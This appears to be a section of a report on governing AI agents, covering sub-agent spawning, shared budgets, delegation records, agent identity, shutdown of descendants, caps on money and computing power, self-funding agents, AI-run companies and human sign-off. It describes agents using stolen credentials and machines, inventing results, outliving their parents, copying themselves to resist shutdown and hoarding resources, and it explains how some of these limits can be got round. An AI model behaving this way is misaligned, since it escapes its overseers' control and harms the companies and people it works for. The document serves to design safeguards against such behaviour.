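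Two agents are peers if neither started the other or has authority over it. The agents on the July message board were peers, although one handed out assignments as if it were in charge. Claude Code has a useful rule for such cases. A sub-agent may take direction from the agent that launched it, but no message from any agent counts as the user's approval or changes the sub-agent's permissions.

An agent hired from another company is the hardest to control. The other company chooses the agent's model, harness and permissions, and the agent may start sub-agents without the customer's knowledge. The customer has to rely on a contract and on sending as little data as possible.

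Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind address this wider setting in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They treat delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work, whether the parties are people or AI agents. They also propose dividing a job until somebody can verify the result of each part. The company could check a hired agent's forecast of next month's bill against the invoice. A claim that nobody will ever need a particular archive would be much harder to check, so the company shouldn't delegate that judgment to an outsider.

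### How five sub-agents become 156 agents

Suppose each agent may start five others, down to three layers below the main agent, and each receives its own $500 limit:

| Layer | Agents in this layer | Agents so far | Total they may spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1 | 1 | $500 |
| First layer of sub-agents | 5 | 6 | $3,000 |
| Second layer | 25 | 31 | $15,500 |
| Third layer | 125 | 156 | $78,000 |

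With *b* sub-agents for each agent and *d* layers, the total is

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1).

The company thought it had authorised $500, but the agents could spend $78,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit. That is nearly four months of the savings they were supposed to find. A fourth layer would bring the number of agents to 781.

Unlike permission to read a file, money runs out when an agent uses it. An agent can give five sub-agents its reading permission without creating more access than it had, but if it gives each of them its $500 limit, it allows $2,500 of new spending. A budget for the whole tree therefore needs a stricter rule, under which an agent's own spending plus everything it allocates to its sub-agents cannot exceed what it received. Under that rule, all 156 agents would share $500, an average of about $3.20 each.

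In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, each agent can have five active sub-agents at a time by default, whatever its own layer. Each sub-agent that can start others also gets its own allowance of running slots. These separate limits multiply the number of agents that can be running and using tokens, but they don't multiply a spending limit.

Codex can instead apply one token budget to the whole tree of agents. In Vaughan's example, 50,000 tokens remain when the main agent starts two sub-agents. They use 12,000 and 18,000, a follow-up task uses another 15,000, and Codex warns that 5,000 are left. When those run out, it aborts the turn. But if a user forks the session itself, the new session starts with its own budget, which brings back the original problem.

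In *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), Vaughan cites a public bug report of runaway spawning, in which 248 sessions created over two days used up a weekly token allowance roughly 20 to 50 times faster than a single agent would. This is only one report, but it suggests that agents should have a shared budget before they are allowed to start sub-agents at will.

### Forbidding sub-agents, or limiting them

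A ban on sub-agents prevents this multiplication and keeps the work in one record. It also makes the survey of twelve departments slower and puts all the details into one context window. A deployer can enforce a ban by changing Codex's settings or removing the relevant tool from Claude Code. With OpenAI's Responses API, which lets other companies build its models into their software, the deployer can leave the feature off. OpenAI also suggests a weaker option, which is to instruct the model in a message not to start sub-agents unless the user asks.

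Even a technical ban on creating sub-agents may leave an agent other ways to get help from agents. An agent that can run commands might launch another agent as an ordinary program, and the July agents recruited agents that OpenAI had already started. A ban therefore needs a sandbox that also restricts which programs and services the agent can reach.

Limits on depth and number are less drastic. The default limits vary widely:

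| Product | Layers of sub-agents | Agents running at once | Total in a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 open agent threads | No limit listed |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 sub-agents | No limit |
| OpenAI's Responses API | No fixed limit | 3 sub-agents | No fixed limit |

A depth limit prevents the fastest growth in the number of agents. If each agent creates five sub-agents, going from three layers to one cuts the total from 156 agents to six. OpenAI recommends keeping Codex's limit of one layer unless the user specifically needs more, because a deeper tree can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of spawning. But a depth limit doesn't stop an agent from starting hundreds of sub-agents directly beneath itself.

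A limit on how many agents run at once controls the rate of work, but not the total. If twenty sub-agents each take ten minutes and the main agent replaces them as they finish, it can use 2,880 in a day. Claude Code doesn't check its limit when resuming a finished sub-agent, so the number running can rise above twenty, and the limit doesn't apply at all in a mode called ultracode. In the Responses API, the setting that caps tool calls stops working when developers turn on sub-agents.

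These defaults also change quickly. According to claudefa.st, a website about Claude Code, Anthropic's documentation still ruled out sub-agents starting their own sub-agents in June 2026, even though a new release had made this possible. A company that depends on a limit should set it explicitly and test it after each update.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* warns that agents may start sub-agents or follow long delegation chains "in ways that are not always visible to operators". In a delegation chain, a person gives authority to an agent, which passes authority on to its sub-agents.

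One of the agencies' scenarios starts with a small, unintended flaw in coordination, which causes agents to keep replanning and handing vague tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

The main rule on delegation is part of one line in a list of advice for developers and vendors, which says they should prohibit agents from starting "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that every delegation needs approval, a time limit and a record, or that an agent may delegate without approval if it sets a time limit and keeps a record. The second reading fits the grammar better and is more practical, since nobody would carefully review requests for 155 sub-agents.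 A company that copies this line into its own policy should state which reading it intends.

In their non-binding guidance, the agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Switching off a company's servers arguably isn't such a task, so a cautious reader might limit the cloud agent to surveying them.

### Authority that can only shrink

Under this rule, a sub-agent may never have authority that its parent lacks. If *A* is the set of actions an agent may take, then

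*A*(sub-agent) ⊆ *A*(parent).

This prevents an agent that can't delete servers from creating one that can. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec also forbids agents from doing this, but a permission system can enforce the rule.

Claude Code mostly follows this rule, but a person can define a sub-agent with access to an outside service that the main agent can't use directly. The purpose is to keep the descriptions of rarely used tools out of the main agent's context window. However, the main agent may still be able to use the service by asking the sub-agent. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which somebody with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them.

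Permissions can also spread upwards. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to every agent in the session, including the main one. A user who thinks they are letting only the marketing sub-agent restart servers may be giving all thirteen agents that permission.

The rule also allows authority to stay the same at every step, and in practice it often does. All agents in a Responses API tree have the same tools. In OpenAI's newer Agents API, sub-agents can inherit the main agent's connections to outside services and the credentials for them. If the cloud agent has an administrator's login, a sub-agent that only needs to read a bill might have it too. Least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, is a better standard because it requires authority to shrink when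 the task does.

Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions can still be difficult. If a Claude Code user has told the main agent to skip permission prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, even when their own settings are stricter. Codex similarly applies the permissions chosen during a session to new sub-agents, whatever their default settings. In Claude Code, limiting a sub-agent to a short list of tools is more dependable, because the list applies in every permission mode. To prevent the sub-agent from changing files, the list must leave out both the editing tools and the tool for running commands, since commands can change files too.

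Two agents can also break a rule together while each stays within its permissions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply may contain related information that the advisory agent shouldn't combine with what it already knows. Each agent's actions are allowed on their own, so the bank can detect the breach only by looking at both agents' records.

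### Expiry dates and recorded grants

Together, a time limit and a record make delegation much easier to supervise. For the cloud bill, a recorded chain might look like this:

| Who grants it | Who receives it | Authority | Budget | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Cloud agent | Read billing and usage records; stop and restart servers | $500 | In three months |
| Cloud agent | Marketing sub-agent | Read marketing's billing and usage records | $20 of the $500 | In one hour |
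| Marketing sub-agent | Storage sub-agent | Read marketing's storage costs | $5 of the $20 | In 30 minutes |

The time limits stop forgotten sub-agents from keeping access for months. They also make stolen credentials less useful, because a thief who finds the storage sub-agent's key the next day can't use it. Codex applies a time limit to one kind of work by default. When it starts a sub-agent for each row of a spreadsheet, each has 30 minutes, which the user can change.

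An expiry date fails if the agent can renew it. In Claude Code, a deployer can stop a sub-agent after a fixed number of turns, but the main agent can then resume it. Expiry also fails if a system checks permission once and reuses the answer. The Five Eyes agencies describe a customer-service agent that relies on old permission decisions after an attacker has taken over one of its components. They recommend checking permission again at every request. An expiry date also can't undo lasting acts. A sub-agent with permission for one hour could still sign a three-year contract.

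Records of who granted each permission let an investigator trace an action back to a person. If a sub-agent stops the payroll server, the records should show whether the company authorised that, the cloud agent added it to the task, or the sub-agent exceeded its instructions. Records alone don't prevent harm, but a program can check them before each action and block any action that no valid permission covers.

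Current products record some of this. In the Agents API, OpenAI gives every sub-agent an identifier and records which agent requested it. Developers can trace any command to the agent that ran it. The Responses API also records when one agent starts another, but it encrypts the messages between agents. In OpenAI's example, even the task that the main agent assigns is encrypted. This is a serious omission in the record of a delegation chain, because a company using this system could prove that the cloud agent started a marketing sub-agent but might be unable to show what it told the sub-agent to do.

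The Five Eyes agencies note that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find. A short, structured record of each grant would be more useful for most checks than a full transcript, though investigators will sometimes need both. The agencies also recommend that agents be unable to change the logs.

### A separate identity for each agent

If thirteen agents share one login, the cloud provider's records show one user. The company could learn that an agent stopped the payroll server, but not which one, and it couldn't cut off one agent without cutting off all of them.

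The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. The organisation would keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that aren't on it. This would limit what sub-agents that operators can't see could do, but only if the outside systems check the register. The identifiers in OpenAI's Agents API help the developer tell agents apart, but if all the agents use the same credentials for a cloud account, the cloud provider may still see a single user.

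*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes carrying this information between systems by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. One digital credential would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and a third, called a delegation token, would state what that user allows that agent to do. The cloud provider could check all three before stopping a server. The paper also proposes turning permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that software can enforce and people can inspect.

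This would show whether the finance director authorised the agent, which a shared password cannot do. It would not show that the agent understood the instruction or that its actions served the company. An attacker who takes over a properly registered agent also gains the trust placed in it. In one Five Eyes scenario, an attacker uses a trusted purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because they record only the actions of a legitimate agent.

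Identity rules also create administrative work. A survey that uses hundreds of sub-agents for a few minutes each would need hundreds of identities, and a system would have to issue and cancel them automatically. If that system lets an agent register any sub-agent, the register will be complete but won't restrict which sub-agents are created.

### Shutdown that reaches every descendant

Stopping the main agent doesn't necessarily stop the agents beneath it. In some configurations of Claude Code, a nested sub-agent can outlast the sub-agent that started it and report to the main conversation instead. A sub-agent may also leave a command running after its turn ends. Under a shutdown rule, a single instruction would have to stop the main agent, all its descendants and the programs they started.

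To do this, the harness needs an accurate tree showing which agent created which. OpenAI's Responses API names agents by their position in the tree, so "/root/reviewer/tester" is a sub-agent of "/root/reviewer". That makes it easy to find every agent below a given one. But the tree won't include an agent that somebody started another way, or one that belongs to another company.

A sub-agent that the user stops must also stay stopped. In Claude Code, Claude can restart a sub-agent it stopped itself by sending it a message, but if the user stopped the sub-agent, the harness blocks such messages. This is sensible, because otherwise the main agent could reverse the user's decision just by continuing its work.

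Cancelling credentials is a useful second method. If every sub-agent's access depends on the grant to the main agent, cancelling that grant cuts them all off, including any the harness no longer tracks. This wouldn't have been enough in July, when agents found credentials that nobody had granted them. It also doesn't stop the charges for a server a sub-agent has already rented. The company therefore needs a list of what the agents have started as well as a list of the agents, and somebody has to check that a sudden stop hasn't left a server half moved.

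### Whether the number of agents matters

One objection to numerical limits is that they are arbitrary. A single agent with a large budget and an administrator's login can do more damage than fifty agents that can only read bills. An agent limited to six sub-agents can also assign two departments to each, so the limit barely changes the company's exposure. If the aim is to limit spending or access, limiting those directly makes more sense.

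This is largely right, but the number of agents affects how quickly a mistake does damage. Suppose there are twelve departments, each takes ten minutes, and a mistake in the instructions makes the agents stop servers that are in use. If one agent is working alone and somebody notices the first outage after fifteen minutes, the agent will have finished one department and started on the second, so they can still protect the other ten. Twelve agents working at once would have finished all twelve departments by then.

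More sub-agents are also harder to supervise, because each one adds a task message that might omit a restriction and a record that somebody may need to read. A limit on how many run at once is therefore reasonable, even though no calculation shows that the right number is 20, as in Claude Code, or three, as in the Responses API. The company could base its limit on how many departments it could tolerate failing before anyone reacted.

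A strict limit on the number of agents could make a system less safe. The Five Eyes agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, with firm boundaries between them, so that a fault in one does less damage. In the cloud bill example, twelve sub-agents could read the records while another agent had permission to stop servers. If the company allowed only one agent, that agent would need both kinds of access, and an instruction hidden in any department's records could then reach an agent able to stop servers.

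## Limits on computing power, money and access

A company can directly limit what its agents spend and access, however many it runs. It needs different limits for different resources because they come from different suppliers, some of which can't tell that their customer is an agent.

| Resource | What the cloud agent could gain | Who controls the supply | Where a limit can take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
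| Computing power | Rented servers; more tokens for its own model | The cloud provider and the company running the model | The account's quota and the model provider's meter |
| Money | A card, a bank balance or a cryptocurrency wallet | Banks and payment companies; for a wallet, whoever has the key | Before a payment goes through |
| Data | Billing records, customer files, salaries | The company and outside websites | Before the agent reads it, since nobody can reliably recall a copy |
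| Credentials and access | An administrator's login | Whoever issued the login | When somebody issues it, at each use, and by cancelling it |

### Using a resource and holding it

An agent might rent a server for an hour to test a cheaper setup, or reserve it for a year and decide later what to do with it. Much of the worry about instrumental convergence is about the second case, where the agent holds computing power rather than just using it.

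A deployer can often let an agent use a resource without handing it over. The harness can attach a password to a request without showing the password to the model. The company's purchasing system can pay an invoice that the agent submits, so the agent needs no account of its own. A database can return the total cost of the marketing department's servers without releasing the underlying records. These intermediaries take work to build and slow the agent down a little, but they leave much less for a thief or a misdirected agent to take.

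Computing power is probably the easiest resource to limit this way. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, point out that suppliers can detect it, measure it and refuse it, down to an agent's individual tokens and tool calls. They propose issuing an agent's allowance as a signed licence with a budget and an expiry date. The chip itself would check the licence and stop working without a valid one, using hardware that so far exists only as prototypes. An allowance that expires also can't build up into a reserve. (Some laws count computing power too, but they count what a developer used to train a model, not what an agent uses at work.)

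### Ceilings per task and ceilings on the total

The cloud agent's scope record caps its spending at $500 per task. If the company assigns forty such tasks a month, its agents can spend $20,000 without breaking any limit, which is the entire saving the cloud agent is supposed to find. A budget shared among sub-agents limits their combined spending within a single task, but it doesn't limit the total across tasks.

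A ceiling on the total covers all tasks over some period, such as a month. One runaway task can use up the month's allowance in the first week and leave nothing for the others, so the company needs a ceiling on each task as well as on the total.

Either ceiling can also miss promises to pay later, so a useful ceiling has to count the full commitment. If the agent signs a three-year contract for servers at $50,000 a month, the company may pay nothing that day but will owe $1.8 million.

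### When the agent earns money

A spending cap works best when the deployer supplies the money and the money runs out. Suppose instead that the company lets its agent buy and resell server time, and keep the proceeds as working capital. If the agent starts with *S*₀ and its stock grows by a fraction *r* each week, then after *n* weeks it has

*S* = *S*₀ × (1 + *r*)ⁿ.

If an agent's resources grow by 10% a week, they will be about 142 times larger after a year (1.1⁵²), so an agent that began with $500 would have about $71,000. Few businesses could sustain such a return, and at 1% a week the resources would grow by only about two thirds in a year. But at 10% they would double roughly every seven weeks, which would give the company little warning.

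Whether a cap prevents this depends on what it counts:

| Rule for an agent that starts with $500 and earns 10% a week | What the agent has after a year |
|---|---|
| At most $500 for each purchase | About $71,000, because it can split large purchases |
| At most $500 of net spending (payments minus income) | About $71,000, because its income exceeds its payments |
| At most $500 of payments in any week | $3,100, because it can earn only $50 a week on the $500 it reinvests |
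| At most $500 held, with the surplus going to the company each week | $500, and the company has received $2,600 |

The third rule slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and it fails if the agent buys something that rises in value without further payments. Only the last rule limits how much the agent can hold. It has to count server time, cryptocurrency and prepaid credits as well as cash, or the agent could stay under the ceiling by converting cash into one of the others. The company also has to set the ceiling high enough for the agent to pay its suppliers, which means letting the agent keep some reserve.

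### Claude's shop

Anthropic's shop trials suggest agents were far from earning such returns in 2025. In the first trial, Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

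These were mostly failures of business sense, and the shop's small balance limited the damage. A spending limit would not have prevented the error with the imaginary account, which was about where income should go. In a second trial, newer models with better tools did much better, partly because Anthropic made them check costs before quoting a price. They still favoured signing a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until somebody mentioned that US law bans trading in onion futures.

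Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that an agent running a vending machine would profit from additional stock. An agent that runs a shop and keeps its profits could therefore more plausibly compound its resources, by reinvesting in stock, than one that reduces a bill.

### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent that earned enough could pay for its own servers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts online without continuing human participation. To qualify, a system must work without live oversight, fund itself without a fixed human sponsor, be able to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change.

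An agent could acquire these in stages:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | Ending the process or cancelling its credentials |
| 2 | Cover its own costs and buy its own services | Shutting down the server or account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys and memory | Removing copies faster than it starts them |
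| 4 | Change its own strategies, tools and code as suppliers respond | No single supplier could do it |

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue covers its operating costs over some period, such as a week:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

The last term covers failed attempts, which can be expensive for an agent that often has to start again. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that its maker says costs about a dollar an hour to run. If the blogging agent had run that model all week, it would have spent about $168 and had about $32 left for everything else. The figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent has broken even, but they suggest that the threshold is low.

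At the third level, the number of copies depends on how fast the agent starts them and how fast others remove them. If suppliers remove ten copies a day and the agent starts twelve, the number grows by two a day. Each copy also has to cover its own costs or draw on the others' earnings, so an agent with a thin margin could lose copies even if nobody removed them.

Many of the parts already exist. Software can control a cryptocurrency wallet, some services sell computing power and access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and agents can deploy code to rented servers. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet, has some of the four properties. The project Spore.fun lets agents with wallets reproduce and compete. Most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrencies, and a change in one platform's rules could end that income.

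The main thing agents lack is the ability to work reliably over long periods. Small errors build up, and an agent that changes its own instructions may get worse at tasks it used to do well. Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, though that score dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to agents in late 2026. Qu and colleagues found no broad benchmark that measures both revenue and costs, so nobody can tell from test scores how close today's agents are to covering their own costs.

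The break-even condition also assumes that the agent pays for what it uses. The agents in the July attack used other people's machines without paying. An agent that steals computing power can keep running long before it could make an honest profit, so suppliers can't treat the lack of profitable agents as a reason to wait.

Qu and colleagues assume that a self-sovereign agent keeps the objective its developer chose, such as earning revenue, so it need not have a goal of its own. But there may no longer be anyone who can withdraw that objective.

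They expect most early builders to keep some financial control, because builders want the profits. If all the copies share one wallet, the builder can stop them from growing by withdrawing the money. Somebody who releases an agent as an experiment might give each copy its own wallet and walk away.

### The case for letting AI-run companies hold property

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that AI agents would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and the digital keys that prove an agent is acting for it. The agent in charge could give others narrow permissions, such as inspecting settings or spending up to $100. Sellers could check those permissions before accepting an order.

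Part of the purpose is to lead a victim from an agent's act to a company with assets, and from there to a human owner. The more ambitious part is to influence the agents themselves, and here instrumental convergence becomes an argument for letting agents control property:

1. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals.
2. If it holds them through a company, courts can take them away.
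3. An agent that recognises this will avoid acts that put the company's property at risk.

The argument requires that a fine would make an agent's goal harder to reach, though the agent needn't feel fear or want anything in a human sense. For many tasks, a fine wouldn't have that effect. When the cloud agent is about to meet its target, for example, it has little use for whatever is left in its account.

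The owner can also take the profits, which leaves the agent with less to lose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that owners might let successful agents spend some of the company's assets on the agents' own goals. That would reward agents by funding their pursuit of self-set goals, which developers' published standards try to rule out.

An agent that can get computing power elsewhere also has less reason to protect the company's property. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for agents whose actions affect the public, and require businesses to check that agents are registered. One worry is that a deceptive agent might build up resources until it could turn on people. Arbel and colleagues reply that property inside a registered company is at least visible and can be confiscated. This is reasonable when the alternative is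 a hidden wallet, but many agents could do their jobs without owning property.

Two governments have considered similar companies. In a Fortune commentary (2026), Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of Norm Ai argued that a legal form gives people seeking damages a defined entity to claim against. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the secretary of state would run the scheme and the chief executive founded the firm building it. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2026), would set up a supervised trial in which an AI agent manages a company with exactly one owner and a stated purpose. The owner would have to keep the company's capital above a minimum. This protects creditors but doesn't limit the company's growth, so a company whose assets grew by 10% a week would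 meet the requirement more easily every week.

Argentina's bill would make human shareholders optional. An AI-run company would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). Congress was still considering the bill in August.

### Laws that deny AI systems property

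By contrast, the US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against AI personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Denying personhood should in practice prevent AI agents from owning property, since only a legal person can hold title to it. These laws don't seem to have been written mainly with agents' finances in mind. Utah's, for example, also denies personhood to plants and the weather, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes.

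The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would prohibit legal recognition of an AI system as an entity capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to" property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Any assets associated with the system would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill would also bar AI systems from managing companies, so the kind of company proposed in Delaware could not be formed in Ohio. Fox News reported that Missouri legislators had introduced a bill that would also prevent AI systems from owning property.

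On the more natural reading of the ban on "controlling" property, a company can still give an agent a budget, but the agent may spend it only as its owner's tool. This has a clear advantage over an AI-run company with limited liability, because a deployer can't leave its debts with a separate company that has too little money to pay them. This approach gives up the leverage that Arbel and colleagues want, but the company with the cloud agent would lose little, since it can switch the agent off.

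### When the owner has vanished

Suppose the owner of a trading agent disappears. The agent has $71,000 and keeps paying for its own servers. A customer it harmed wants compensation, and somebody needs to decide whether the agent should continue running.

Delaware's draft deals fairly well with an owner's death. The owner automatically stops being a member, a company without a member dissolves, and the owner's legal representative may wind it up. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint a receiver to do so instead. But the draft doesn't list disappearance among the events that end membership. A creditor or the state's attorney general could ask the court to dissolve the company for cause, and the causes listed include too little capital, unlawful activity and acting outside the stated purpose. A profitable agent that gave no such cause might carry on for years. During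 the trial, the owner would have to be a Delaware company or similar body, which might outlast the people who ran it. The state could, however, suspend its participation.

The customer does better than the public under this arrangement because the customer can sue a company that has money. Under the Ohio bill, the assets would belong to whoever was responsible for the agent, and the customer couldn't sue the agent. If only the owner was responsible, the customer would have a claim against someone who can't be found. The bill refers to responsibility for development, deployment or operation, so a court might look to the company that made the model. But it would be odd to give that company $71,000 it had no part in earning, and the bill makes developers liable only in narrower circumstances, such as a design defect.

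Neither approach gives anyone control of money in a cryptocurrency wallet. A receiver can show a court order to a bank, but spending from the wallet requires a key that only the agent might have. Qu and colleagues recommend making it possible to freeze or seize such an agent's funds while keeping the people who enabled or profited from the agent liable. Yet they explain that nobody can disable these wallets at the network level. A court could still order an exchange or a cloud provider to refuse the agent's payments.

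A better safeguard would stop the agent unless a person regularly renewed its permission to run. Signed licences for computing power could do this, because an agent whose licence had expired would stop however much money it had. Delaware could partly achieve the same effect by dissolving any company whose owner failed to confirm, say every 90 days, that they were still responsible for it.

Chandra and colleagues would let the people an agent affects decide on renewal. Supporters and objectors would each contribute a special currency, and each side's strength would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who gave 4 each would count as (5 × √4)² = 100, while one objector who gave 36 would count as 36, so the supporters would win despite giving less in total. Greater net support would release more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that support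 could not raise.

The agent would have no currency of its own, so it couldn't convert its earnings directly into permission to run. It might still persuade or deceive the people who decide whether it runs, and Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. Their system is also unsuitable for agents that could do irreversible harm, and it seems far too elaborate for a small company's cloud account.

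### What suppliers can check

Cloud providers, banks and payment companies are well placed to enforce limits because an agent needs their services whatever its owner intended. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) set out proposals from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. Agents would have to show identification for higher-risk activities, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. Like a car's licence plate, the identifier would show a cloud provider only a code, which a registry could trace to a responsible person if something went wrong.

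Under their plan, each supplier could decide how much to check, or whether to check at all. Arbel and colleagues would make checks compulsory and hold businesses jointly liable for failing to carry them out. Compulsory checks look better for rentals of large amounts of computing power, because a rogue agent would choose a provider that profits from skipping them. For small purchases, checking could easily cost more than the harm it prevented.

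An identity check would catch an agent that has no human owner to name, but not one that misuses a genuine account. Agents can also hire people online to do jobs in the physical world, which could include passing an identity check.

For payments, a deployer could use a signed mandate, a digital document that states what an agent may buy. For the cloud bill it might work like this:

1. The finance director signs a mandate allowing the agent to pay one cloud provider up to $500 in total over three months.
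2. The agent attaches the mandate to each order.
3. The payment company checks the signature, the payee, the date and how much of the $500 remains.
4. If any check fails, the payment company declines the payment.

The third step matters most because if the payment company compared each order with the $500 limit but didn't count earlier payments, the mandate would limit only the size of each purchase. Qu and colleagues mention two new payment frameworks, Google's AP2 and x402, as examples of how machines could make payments without a person involved. A mandate makes such payments safer by having the person decide at the start, but it provides no way to check whether the agent is spending the money sensibly.

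It also limits only the money going out. Hadfield and colleagues observe that the new payment protocols mostly standardise transactions and don't address agents that accumulate wealth. They suggest restricting which transactions agents may make and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. A bank could also enforce the ceiling on holdings from the trading example by automatically sending any surplus to the owner's account, without having to judge the agent's motives.

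If these restrictions are too tight, agents and their owners may turn to cryptocurrency, which often has no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. Most deployers would lose nothing from this. But training alone may not be enough, as the payment from a stranger's wallet suggests. It also covers only models whose developers take part, and people can remove it from models they download. Arbel and colleagues point to a public copy of a downloadable OpenAI model that users had already stripped of most of its safeguards.

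## Which decisions need human sign-off, and whether sign-off works

A payment mandate lets a person decide once, before the job starts. Other decisions come up while the agent is working, and the company may want sign-off for some of them, meaning the agent has to wait until a person approves.

In the OpenAI paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argued that some decisions, such as making a large payment that nobody could reverse, are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of getting them wrong. Keeping a "human in the loop" is an older idea, with roots in fields such as aviation, but the paper set out how it might work for agents built on language models. It also identified two difficulties that have since turned out to be serious. The approver may not know enough to understand what they are approving, and someone who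 has to approve many things will think about each one only briefly.

### When asking is worth it

Asking takes up a person's time and makes the agent wait. Whether it is worth it depends on *p*, the chance that the action is a mistake, *d*, the chance that the approver would notice, *L*, the loss the mistake would cause, and *c*, the cost of asking. Sign-off pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 30 seconds of an approver's time costs 50 cents, one request in 1,000 is a mistake, and the approver catches half of the mistakes. Asking for sign-off is worth it only if a mistake would cost more than $1,000. Stopping the wrong test server would probably cost less than that, while a payroll outage would probably cost far more.

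Five features of a step are good reasons to ask:

- The step is irreversible, so the company can't limit the loss by correcting the mistake later.
- It affects outsiders, who never agreed to the risk and whose losses the company may leave out of its own calculation.
- It exceeds a set sum, counting everything the company would owe in future.
- It widens the agent's permissions. The permission itself may do no harm, but it increases the damage that later mistakes could do.
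- It changes the goal. One careless approval could then make a hundred later steps look authorised.

The Five Eyes agencies similarly recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest requiring human approval for system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. These factors leave out *d*, but approval offers little protection if the approver can't understand the request, however much is at stake.

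Applied to the cloud bill, the five criteria give these results:

| What the agent wants to do | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read billing reports to find idle servers | Free | It changes nothing and costs almost nothing |
| Draft a list of other possible savings | Free | The draft stays in the agent's workspace |
| Stop an idle test server | Free but logged | Anyone can restart it |
| Rent a server for an hour to test a cheaper setup | Free but logged | The cost is well within the $500 limit |
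| Delete an old archive | Approval needed | Irreversible |
| Move the company's website to a cheaper server | Approval needed | An outage would affect customers |
| Sign a three-year discount deal | Approval needed | It exceeds the sum |
| Get an administrator's login to see the whole bill | Approval needed | It widens the agent's permissions |
| Cancel unused software licences | Approval needed | It changes the goal |
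| Use another company's login that it found online | Forbidden | The company has no right to permit this |
| Switch off the record of its own actions | Forbidden | Nobody could then check the rest of its work |

Logging lets a person review far more actions than they could approve one by one. Shavit and colleagues add that actions that can be reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse. Somebody also has to read the log in time. If the agent stops the payroll server on Monday and payday is Wednesday, a weekly review on Friday is too late.

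Forbidding some actions outright protects against a tired approver as well as against the agent. Anthropic similarly designed Claude Code's automated check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The Five Eyes agencies would hold a request to delete logs for human review rather than forbid it. The cloud agent doesn't need that exception because its job gives it no good reason to touch the logs.

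The agencies also recommend that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when approval is necessary. The company therefore has to turn the table into triggers that software can recognise, such as a delete command or a payment. The triggers should also account for how many actions the agent takes at once, because stopping one idle server is easy to undo, but stopping forty together could take down several services before anyone works out which server mattered.

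### What the approver can see

Approving "cut the bill by a fifth" is very different from approving a command that deletes a folder. Approvals differ in what they cover and in what the approver can see:

| What the person approves | Example | What they can see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Cancel unused licences as well | The aim, the budget and the deadline | How the agent will go about it |
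| A plan | Stop 40 idle servers, then move three archives | The intended steps and their order | What the agent will do if a step fails |
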